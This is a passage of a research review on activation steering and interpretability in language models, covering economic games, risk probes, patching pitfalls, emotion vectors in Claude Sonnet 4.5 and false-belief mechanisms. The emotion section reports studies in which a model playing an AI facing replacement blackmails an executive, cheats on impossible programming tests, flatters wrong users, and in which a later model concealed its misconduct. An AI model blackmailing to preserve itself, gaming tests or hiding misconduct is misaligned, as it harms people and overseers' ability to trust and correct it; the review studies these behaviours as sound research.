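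The model's justifications changed along with the gifts. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a steering strength of −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at +3. "Kind" rose from 0 to 1.1 times per answer. The steering vector stays on while the model writes and can change the wording directly, so these counts do not show that the model gave more because it had kinder reasons.

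In some games, steering changed the model's wording much more than the amount of money it chose. One game tells the model that it has cost another player $100 and asks how much it will pay in compensation. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism rating of the model's wording tripled, while the payment rose by only half.

Adding a forgiveness vector, built in the same way, made the model's justifications sound more forgiving in every game but made several of its choices less forgiving, so scoring only the justifications would have given the wrong direction for the effect on those choices. In one game, the model could pay $5 to make a player who had taken too much lose $15, and the vector made it more willing to do so.

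The results are less clear-cut in the trust games after a betrayal. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step, whereas the unsteered model tended to express sympathy for the other player and look forward to the return. The steered model's text fits the amount it sent quite well, but that amount conflicts with GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the text.

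Sun and Zhang also made vectors for what the model expects of others. These shifted its predictions of another player's gift more than the altruism vector did. In the trust game, an investor may send more out of generosity or because the banker seems likely to return it, so the rise from 16.4 to 43.2 percent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could reflect either reason.

### Risk-taking by prompt, feature and probe

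Most simulations control a model through its prompt, so Fan and colleagues compared steering with prompting. In their lottery, Llama 3.3 70B chooses between 50 tokens (the game's currency) for certain and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. They varied the prize to find the switching point, the prize above which the model prefers the gamble. A player who cares only about the average payoff switches at 100 tokens.

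| Intervention | Switching point |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Persona that "slightly" likes risk | about 20 |
| Two risk-related SAE features, at different strengths | about 50 to 75 |
| Probe direction, at different strengths | about 30 to 200 |
| Six worked examples, with varying shares of risky choices | 97 to 101 |
| Instruction to reason before answering | about 140 |

Persona prompts had abrupt effects. The model gambled on tiny prizes when its persona "slightly" liked risk, but a persona that "barely" liked risk made no difference. Steering with features and probes gave intermediate results, and at the right strength, a probe direction put the switching point within about 2 tokens of a chosen target.

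Stronger prompts narrowed this advantage outside the lottery. In the ultimatum game, the smallest offer the model accepted ranged from about 10 to 40 tokens, depending on how many of the worked examples in the prompt showed an offer being accepted. When the model listed uses for a brick, telling it to reason first raised its creativity score by 1.52 points on a ten-point scale, whereas boosting creativity features lowered it by 0.23. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an Alignment Forum post that compares feature steering with prompting on two Llama models, also concludes that prompting is more reliable for now.

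Even in the lottery, the comparison is not exact, because Fan and colleagues ran the worked examples on a separate installation of the model. Without any intervention, the switching point on that installation was about 100, not 125.

The lowest switching points are also hard to interpret as risk-seeking. If the prize is 40 tokens, the gamble pays either 40 or nothing, while the safe option always pays 50. Nobody who wants more tokens would gamble, however much they like risk. The prompt labels the choices "Safe Option" and "Risky Option", so the interventions may just make the word "Risky" more likely. Repeating the experiment with neutral labels such as A and B would test this.

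The probe may also detect the size of the prize rather than the model's attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues trained it to separate trials in which the unsteered model gambled from trials in which it chose the safe option. Because the unsteered model gambles mainly when the prize is large, the probe could separate these trials by prize size alone. Steering along the probe's direction might then make the model act as if the prize were bigger, without changing its attitude to risk. Comparing gambles and safe choices at the same prize would remove this confound.

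The ultimatum probe has the same flaw, because the model accepts large offers more often than small ones. Fan and colleagues also label acceptance "high altruism", which is doubtful because a purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, steering in the generous direction made the responder more demanding, which would count as less altruistic under this label.

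### Irrelevant concepts

An ICML 2026 paper, *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection*, tests whether the content of a steering vector affects a model's policy decisions. The researchers gave a model invented policy scenarios and injected vectors for ethical concepts relevant to policymaking or for unrelated themes. The unrelated vectors flipped decisions at least as often as the relevant ones. The policy's framing affected the flip rate more than the kind of concept did.

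A decision can flip in either direction, so two vectors with equal flip rates may still have different effects. A relevant concept might consistently push decisions one way while an irrelevant one changes them in both directions. Still, if a study injects only a "fairness" vector and decisions change, that doesn't show that the concept of fairness caused the change. The studies of games provide somewhat better evidence, because their outcomes usually move in opposite directions when the sign of the vector changes. But a random vector can also raise gifts with one sign and lower them with the other.

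### Causally effective but not mediating

Fan and colleagues' feature rankings offer some evidence that a steered model may reach a choice by a route it does not normally take. When they boosted a risk feature, it became the most active one, although it was not among the top ten in unsteered runs. Under the persona prompt, the top features stayed close to those of the unsteered runs, yet the switching point fell further than it did under steering. A feature outside the top ten could still matter, but the prompt evidently lowered the switching point without producing the state that steering created.

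Strong steering makes such artificial states more likely. At high strengths, Sun and Zhang's model wrote grandiose prose, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and made choices that did not match its stated reasoning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless and pernicious departures from the normal range of activations. Pernicious departures activate hidden pathways that are inactive in normal runs, and these pathways then affect the output.

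A modest push can also move activations outside their normal range if they normally lie along a curve. For example, the midpoint between two opposite points on a circle is the circle's centre, which is not on the curve itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares straight-line steering with a method that follows the curve.

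### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that activation patching can mislead when researchers copy only one direction of an activation, even though it looks safer because it copies values from real runs. Their toy network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output always equals x, which comes from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

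Suppose the input is 1, so the activation is (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in activation from a run with the input 5, where the activation is (5, 0, 5). The difference is (4, 0, 4). Copying only the part that lies along (1, 1, 0) adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third number. The patch used variation in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is normally zero, so it only seems to show where the network stores x.

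Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on a task where it had to identify which of two people in a sentence received an object. Copying one trained direction in a multilayer perceptron removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name, whereas copying the whole perceptron activation strengthened it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the direction's effect dropped to 13.5 percent. They consider the residual stream less prone to this illusion.

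Other researchers have argued that such effects can reveal real causal structure. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a measurement that doesn't depend on which side is right. They compare the effect of a trained direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must contribute about −2. In a small Qwen model, a direction trained to change the verdict on a film review had almost exactly three times the effect of the whole activation at the last layer. Most of the excess disappeared when they stopped rewarding ever larger effects during training.

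Zhang and colleagues' patch shows no such excess, since its 10.3-point effect is well below the 27.0 points from replacing the whole prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching difference-in-means directions, like those of Sun and Zhang, should produce no excess under certain conditions. But their result does not extend to vectors that researchers add at a strength of their choice.

### Many vectors with the same effect

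Many different steering vectors can have the same effect on the average gift. In Ma's approximation, a small injection changes the average gift by the dot product of the injected vector and the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 2), then (0, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 0) all raise the gift by 4, even though the first and last are at right angles. With 4,096 numbers instead of two, there are 4,095 independent directions that a researcher could add to the vector without changing its effect on the average gift. Measuring one average gift therefore hardly narrows the choice of vector, though testing more prompts and outcomes narrows it further.

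*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a related argument and tests it on five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. In Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector barely changed the trait scores. Vectors extracted by two standard methods also produced similar scores, although the cosine between them was as low as −0.54.

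Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker than their argument. A vector of length 1 may be tiny compared with the steering vector, and two vectors will also score alike if neither has much effect. When they used perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the model's raw token scores shifted a lot. For formality in Qwen, the shift was 41 units, compared with 44 for the original steering. So the outputs differed, even if a formality classifier would rate them alike.

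Failed steering is also ambiguous. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report that concepts that seem impossible to steer can become fully steerable after subtle changes in how researchers extract the vector. Walsh and Barkett's null result for risk-taking may therefore reflect their vector as much as the model.

### Controls for steering experiments

Several controls address these problems, but no study of the games uses all of them.

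| Control | Explanation it tests | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random features or directions | Any change of this size would do | Zhang and colleagues, for patching only |
| Irrelevant concepts | The vector's meaning does not matter | *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection* |
| Unrelated task | The vector shifts all numerical answers | Zhang and colleagues |
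| Both signs and several strengths | The change is haphazard | Zhang and colleagues; Sun and Zhang; Fan and colleagues |
| Ratings of coherence | The push has broken the model | Sun and Zhang |
| Position of unsteered runs along the vector | Normal prompts never use the direction | Sun and Zhang; Fan and colleagues |
| Holding features fixed while the persona changes | The features are effective but not mediating | Zhang and colleagues |
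| Copying the whole activation | A trained direction exaggerates the effect | Makelov and colleagues; Tanyel and Ayvaz |

The most obvious gap, and one of the easiest to fill, is that none of the three game studies reports steering with random vectors of the same length. If many random vectors moved the trust investment as far as the generosity vector did, from 16.4 to 43.2 percent, the effect would not be specific to that vector. If hardly any did, researchers could go on to ask whether the vector's effect concerns generosity, equal splits or the number 50.

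## Emotion concepts inside a deployed assistant

Steering can also change the behaviour of a commercial assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. Adding some of these vectors to the model's activations changed which tasks it preferred, how readily it flattered users, how often it cheated on programming tests and whether it attempted blackmail. But the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so a high reading for anger is weak evidence that a simulated person is angry.

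### A vector for each emotion

The researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through actions, thoughts and circumstances. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average to get one vector per emotion.

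These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions that together accounted for half of the variation, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. For example, if activations consisted of two numbers and only the first varied on neutral text, an emotion vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

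The researchers tested the vectors on 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years. They measured each vector's activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and the vector for the implied emotion usually stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, probably because Claude tends to reply with sympathy.

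The vectors might respond to a message about a dead dog only because it shares vocabulary with sad stories. The researchers therefore also tested messages in which only a number changed, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more. The "terrified" reading in later layers was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the user was equally cheerful in both. The vectors evidently respond to what the dose means, and they don't always reflect the user's mood.

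### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's preferences by offering it pairs of activities and comparing the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They tested all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

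They then measured the emotion vectors while the model processed each activity's description. The "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. These correlations are not very surprising, since any measure of how pleasant a description sounds would probably predict the scores too.

In a more informative steering experiment, the researchers added an emotion vector to the tokens that described half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if the model had been indifferent between two activities, a gain of 212 would make it choose the steered one 77 percent of the time, and a loss of 303 would make it choose that one 15 percent of the time. Vectors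 that had originally correlated more positively with the model's preferences also tended to raise scores more when used for steering (r = 0.85 across 35 emotions).

Pushing the activations equally far in arbitrary directions would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. But the pattern does not show that 35 separate emotions affect the model's preferences. The 35 results would still fall close to a line if the vectors share a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant and only that axis affects preferences. The push was also large, at half the average length of an activation and in several layers at once.

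Junyuan Hong repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026). The correlations with preference were nearly the same as Claude's, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering with "content" lowered the scores by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 vectors shifted preferences in the expected direction, and the correlation that was 0.85 in Claude was −0.96 in Llama.

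Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, because pleasant vectors made the model reject unsafe activities more strongly. He attributes the small effects to Llama's narrower range of scores, but that range is only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the pleasant vector's effect is 46 times smaller. Hong also steered at just one layer, which may explain more of the gap. Whatever the cause, the Llama results show that a vector can predict preferences well and still barely affect them.

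### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found similar axes among their vectors. The direction along which the vectors differed most accounted for 26 percent of their variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second accounted for 15 percent and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. These comparisons used the 45 emotions that also appear in a human study from the 1970s.

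The researchers consider this a sanity check, since even simple word vectors might show a similar structure. Hollowell (2026) tested that suggestion in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. He repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories by Claude, and obtained correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. When he averaged only the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token, before any layer runs, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.18. Much of the valence axis therefore comes from the words in the stories, while the arousal axis forms mostly in the layers.

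The arousal result is also less stable. It appeared only in later layers, and when Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from two small open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and found that the correlation with arousal depends on which model wrote the stories. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.45 with stories written by Gemma, but only 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. For valence, the two models reached 0.76 and 0.83.

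The trait directions that Hsu and colleagues found in base models hardly matched human data. Hollowell's result makes it more likely that their extraction method contributed to the poor match. They extracted the directions from text that the models wrote in character, whereas Hollowell gave his model finished stories.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that another AI will soon replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognises the test too often to attempt blackmail. The blackmail rates therefore don't apply to the released version.

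A second test gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The model could cheat by exploiting a regularity in the test lists, but the function would then give wrong sums for other lists. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the researchers added or subtracted a vector scaled to 5 percent of the average length of an activation.

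| Intervention | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 to 70 percent as the strength of "desperate" increased from −10 to +10 percent. The rate fell from about 65 to 10 percent over the same range for "calm".

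Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone cannot explain the results. A lower blackmail rate also doesn't always mean better behaviour. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at low strength but not at high strength, when the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

The intervention was not reliably visible in the model's text. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model wrote in agitated capitals as it cheated. When they added "desperate", it could cheat just as readily while its reasoning sounded composed. In some of Sun and Zhang's games, by contrast, steering changed the wording much more than the amount of money.

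Adding the vector for a pleasant emotion ("happy", "loving" or "calm") made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift", and with "calm" subtracted, it told the user in capitals to see a psychiatrist.

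### Functional emotions and their critics

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves somewhat as a person with an emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts mediate this. They don't claim that the model feels anything. Their experiments could not show that it does, since a vector could change the model's choices whether or not the model felt anything.

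The evidence that the vectors mediate the model's normal behaviour is weaker than the evidence that steering with them changes it. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in versions where the model blackmailed more often. Subtracting the vector eliminated blackmail, which suggests that the model's normal behaviour depends on it. But subtracting a fixed amount may push the activation below any level it normally reaches. A more direct test would hold the "desperate" component at its level in an uneventful version of the emails and leave the rest of each activation unchanged.

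In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) draw on emotion research to object to the term. When people are frightened, their attention narrows and they make decisions faster, and Goldenberg and Gross consider these changes part of the emotion. They argue that Claude's vectors change only its output, and that the vectors represent the concepts of emotions rather than emotional states. They add that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotional state.

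The argument about consistency is not very strong, because averaging over 1,200 stories gives one vector per emotion even if the individual cases vary widely. Goldenberg and Gross also state that the vectors don't narrow the model's attention, but Sofroniew and colleagues' main experiments measured behaviour, not attention. Steering changes the activations that later layers use to calculate how much to draw on each earlier token, so it could affect attention in this technical sense. Researchers could measure whether steering with the "afraid" vector concentrates attention on threatening parts of a prompt.

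In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the model represents situations, such as running out of options under pressure. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector for desperation would partly capture them. She points to Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which pleasant emotion vectors increased destructive actions and unpleasant ones reduced them. A vector for perfectionism, which is not an emotion, had a similar effect to one for paranoia.

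This explanation remains possible because Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 story topics for every emotion but let Claude add circumstances that fit the emotion. In a "desperate" story about finding a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop, the main character's rent cheque has bounced and his phone no longer works. The vector derived from such stories could therefore represent a lack of options as well as desperation. Stories that kept these circumstances fixed and varied only the character's reaction would help separate the two.

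Peiris suggests a different test, which is to measure the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed its own misconduct. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. If the activations of the emotion vectors did not change in the same episodes, the vectors would be failing to capture something that matters for the behaviour.

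### Local and persistent emotions

The emotion vectors reflect different characters at different points in a conversation. On a user's message they mostly reflect the user's emotion, and at the colon before the reply they reflect the emotion of the reply. If Claude writes a story, they can temporarily follow a character in it, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

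Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an assistant, choosing each one's emotion independently so that they could separate the two. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, nearly perpendicular set for the emotion of the other party. Both sets worked the same way for the human, the assistant and characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no direction specific to the assistant's anger.

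The model can recover a character's emotion from earlier text. Each of 16 test passages described two people in different moods and later referred back to them. When "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" reading was low in the early layers and rose in later ones. The model must have retrieved the friend's mood from earlier tokens through attention.

The researchers also looked for an emotional state that persists even when it's irrelevant to the current words. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was right 76 percent of the time for hidden emotions and 39 percent when the character discussed a neutral topic, while chance was 6.7 percent. But the ordinary documents it scored highest contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A persistent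 state could still exist in a form this kind of probe can't detect.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) offers some evidence that two small open models retain information about the emotion in a user's message as they reply. A probe could recover the emotion from activations well into the reply, although the signal faded. It lasted longest for anger and fear. However, a reply to an angry user often has a soothing tone throughout, so the probe may have detected that tone rather than stored information about the user's emotion.

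### When a simulated person is "angry"

Suppose a researcher simulates a woman who has just quarrelled with her boss, then offers her $20 out of $100 in the ultimatum game. A high "angry" reading at the word "quarrelled" shows that anger is relevant there, but the anger could be her boss's. A reading taken just before she answers is better evidence about her response, though it doesn't show that she has been angry since the quarrel. If she rejects the offer, the researcher must still show that the rejection depended on the anger component.

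A low reading is ambiguous too. Sofroniew and colleagues found a separate representation for characters who stay outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry, so a polite but furious participant might not register on the "angry" vector. Readings at single tokens can also mislead. The emotion vectors in Hollowell's study were good at finding emotional passages, but often peaked on an uninformative token within them. For 53 percent of the vectors, the highest reading in a large collection of ordinary text fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word.

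The lack of a known persistent state also affects how researchers should set up simulations. A person who quarrels in one game may still be angry in the next. If a simulation starts each game with a new prompt that omits the quarrel, the model has no information from which to simulate that anger.

Further training as an assistant may also affect a persona's emotions. Compared with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the finished assistant had higher readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lower ones for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (r = 0.90). Sofroniew and colleagues measured it just before the assistant's replies, so the shift may differ when the model plays a survey respondent.

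Such shifts could matter for political surveys. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) gave a German voter-advice questionnaire to Mistral 7B while steering it with emotion vectors. Pleasant emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left and unpleasant ones to the right, but its ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. The result comes from Mistral alone, because two other models gave nearly fixed answers to most of the questions.

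## How models solve false-belief tasks

People in a simulation often differ in what they know as well as in what they feel. Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children can keep track of differences in knowledge. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble was moved. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of the place where Sally believes it is.

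A simulated participant can face the same problem. Suppose the prompt for a trust game states that the banker has decided to return nothing and that the investor doesn't know this. A model playing the investor has to choose as if it had not read about the banker's decision. This differs from estimating an opponent's strategy from past moves, where the prompt doesn't include the strategy.

Language models can solve simple false-belief tasks. Some researchers take this as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want and predict what they will do. But a model might succeed without mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 14B uses many of the same components for tasks involving a person's outdated belief, an outdated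 photograph and a copied variable in a computer program.

### Probes for a character's belief

Earlier work by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked only at beliefs. They used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They then trained linear probes on every attention head of Mistral 7B to predict whether the statement was true, and other probes to predict whether the story's main character believed it.

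Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80 percent accuracy. The model therefore had some information about her belief separate from the facts.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads towards the state "Noor believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent when the character's belief was false and fell from 95 to 85 percent when it was true. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. The model got both versions right for 58 percent of stories, up from 31 percent, so it had become better at distinguishing them. In a DeepSeek model of similar size, this share rose only from 37 to 38 percent. Steering seems mainly to have made that model more likely to give the outdated answer, whether or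 not the character had seen the change.

All of these stories were about people, so they cannot show whether the heads respond specifically to beliefs or to any outdated record.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin and colleagues separated these possibilities with three kinds of prompt. In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, Bob, the truck's owner, moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it.

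The Python version creates a list called `a` and makes `b` a copy of it with `b = a.copy()`. It then changes one item in `a` and reads the item at the same position in `b`, which is still the old one. If the program instead uses `b = a`, which only gives the list a second name, `b` has the new item too.

Each prompt has a counterpart in which the record is up to date, because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after the move, or `b` is only a second name. When the record is out of date, Sahin and colleagues say that it "diverges" from the world.

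They then patched each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads in turn, at the last token of the prompt. To find heads that signal divergence, they paired prompts with the same answer. For example, in one story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice knowing, and in the other it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. The answer to both is Elm Avenue, so if a head only carries the answer, patching its output from the first story into the second should have no effect. If a head signals that Alice's information is out of date, the same patch should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the old location in the second story. Copying an answer cannot explain that effect, because Juniper Lane is not the correct answer to either story.

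To find attention heads that carry the answer, the researchers used pairs of stories with the same divergence but different answers, such as two false-belief stories with the streets swapped. In a third set of pairs, both the divergence and the answer differed.

### Two groups of heads

The heads that signal divergence in belief stories were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that carry the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.21 across all heads. Gemma 2 27B showed a similar division.

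The sum of each head's effects in the first two tests predicted its effect when divergence and the answer changed together (r = 0.98). The divergence effects alone gave a correlation of 0.81, and the answer effects alone gave 0.72. The effects add only approximately, because the best prediction weighted the answer effects by 0.79 instead of 1. Most heads had little effect in any test, so the high correlation depends on a few dozen heads.

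Sahin and colleagues conclude that the two groups combine to produce the answer. The additive pattern alone is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because they patched one head at a time. If each head carries mainly one kind of information, its effect in the third test will match its effect in one of the first two, however the groups interact. The pattern supports the view that the groups do different jobs, but testing how they work together requires changing one group and observing the other.

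The division appeared in all three tasks. The divergence effects of individual heads in belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those in photograph stories and at 0.87 with those in code. For the effects of the answer heads, the correlation was higher between the two kinds of story (0.96) but lower between belief stories and code (0.71).

### Uneven transfer between tasks

Two tasks can use the same heads in different ways, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the signals were interchangeable. They chose 22 heads that signal divergence in belief stories. For each head and task, they calculated the difference between the head's average outputs for outdated and up-to-date records. They then added this difference while the model performed another task, scaling it to the size of the head's usual difference in that task.

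On belief stories, directions from photographs shifted the model's preference towards the wrong answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions did, compared with 20.9 for directions from belief stories and 15.6 for those from code. A logit is the raw score that the output layer gives a token before converting it to a probability. A shift of 20.9 already multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about a billion, so the slightly larger shift from photograph directions makes little practical difference.

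The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions.

| Source of the directions | Belief stories | Photograph stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The directions transferred well to belief stories but less well to the other tasks, especially from code to photographs. A task's own directions had some advantage because the researchers estimated and tested them on the same prompts, but this is unlikely to explain a drop to 23 percent. The signals seem to partly overlap. The overlap is specific to each head, since assigning the directions to the wrong heads within the group reduced the effect to less than one logit either way.

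The stories always mentioned the outdated location first, so the heads might signal "first location" instead of "outdated". Sahin and colleagues tested this with programs, where they could vary position independently. The outputs of the heads chosen for belief stories correlated much more strongly with the difference between a copy and a second name (r = 0.78) than with the item's position (0.30 at most). When the correct answer was at the same position in both programs, patching kept about 90 percent or more of its usual effect. Position therefore doesn't explain the results for code, but it remains a confound in the stories.

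Results from further programs suggest that "divergence" may differ slightly from "false". Suppose a program copies a list and then changes only the first item of the original. The copy as a whole is now out of date, but its second item is still correct. The heads mainly responded to whether the list was a copy, regardless of whether the item in question had changed. If they work the same way in stories, they may signal that Alice has stopped receiving updates, even when the question is about an object that stayed where she last saw it.

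### From Alice's story to the answer

Alice's story illustrates roughly how the mechanism works. As the model reads, it stores information about Elm Avenue and Juniper Lane at the tokens where they occur. At the last token of the prompt, heads in the middle layers add a signal that Alice's information is out of date. Heads in later layers then attend more to Elm Avenue than to Juniper Lane and retrieve the name "Elm Avenue", which the model gives as its answer. If Alice watches the move, the signal is different and the later heads attend more to Juniper Lane.

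Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signal directs attention by changing the activation just before layer 42 and observing 26 answer heads in later layers. In normal false-belief runs, these heads gave 11.5 percent of their attention to the old location and 3.5 percent to the current one. Subtracting four times the average activation difference between false- and true-belief runs made the heads attend more to the current location. Adding it to true-belief runs had the opposite effect.

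The answers changed less than the attention did, possibly because answer heads before layer 42 had already retrieved the correct location. On false-belief stories, 5 percent of answers switched to the current location, while on true-belief stories, 31 percent switched to the old one. Restoring the 26 heads' original queries, the vectors that determine what a head attends to, reversed 21 percent of the shift in preference on false-belief stories and 58 percent on true-belief ones. Redirected attention therefore explains part of the shift, but the signal also reaches the answer in other ways.

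*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the retrieval step in Llama 3 70B in more detail. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance and uses these marks to find the right drink when it reaches the question.

In one experiment, the original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee. In another story, the correct answer was tea, which came first. When, between layers 34 and 52, the researchers copied the last token's activation from the second story into the original, the model answered "beer". The activation must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. After layer 56, the same copying produced "tea", so by then the model had retrieved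 the word itself.

Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal determines whether the model looks up the old or the current value, and that the lookup then finds the right token. Neither the signal nor the lookup has to be specific to beliefs. But to produce the signal, the model must first detect that Alice missed the move, which may require different steps from detecting that a photograph is old. They patched heads only at the last token, so they would have missed belief-specific computation at earlier tokens. They acknowledge that such computation may exist, and that the regular structure of their stories may also let the model rely on abstract templates.

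### A shared slot for beliefs and facts

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) reached a similar view using simpler texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true.

Steele and colleagues used training to find a small set of directions in the activation at the colour word that controls the answer. When they replaced this part of the activation with the matching part from a text about another colour, the model answered with that colour. Directions trained on questions about Anna's belief had 87 to 95 percent of the full effect on questions about reality in three models. They call this part of the activation a "value slot". It holds a colour but does not determine whether the colour counts as a belief or a fact.

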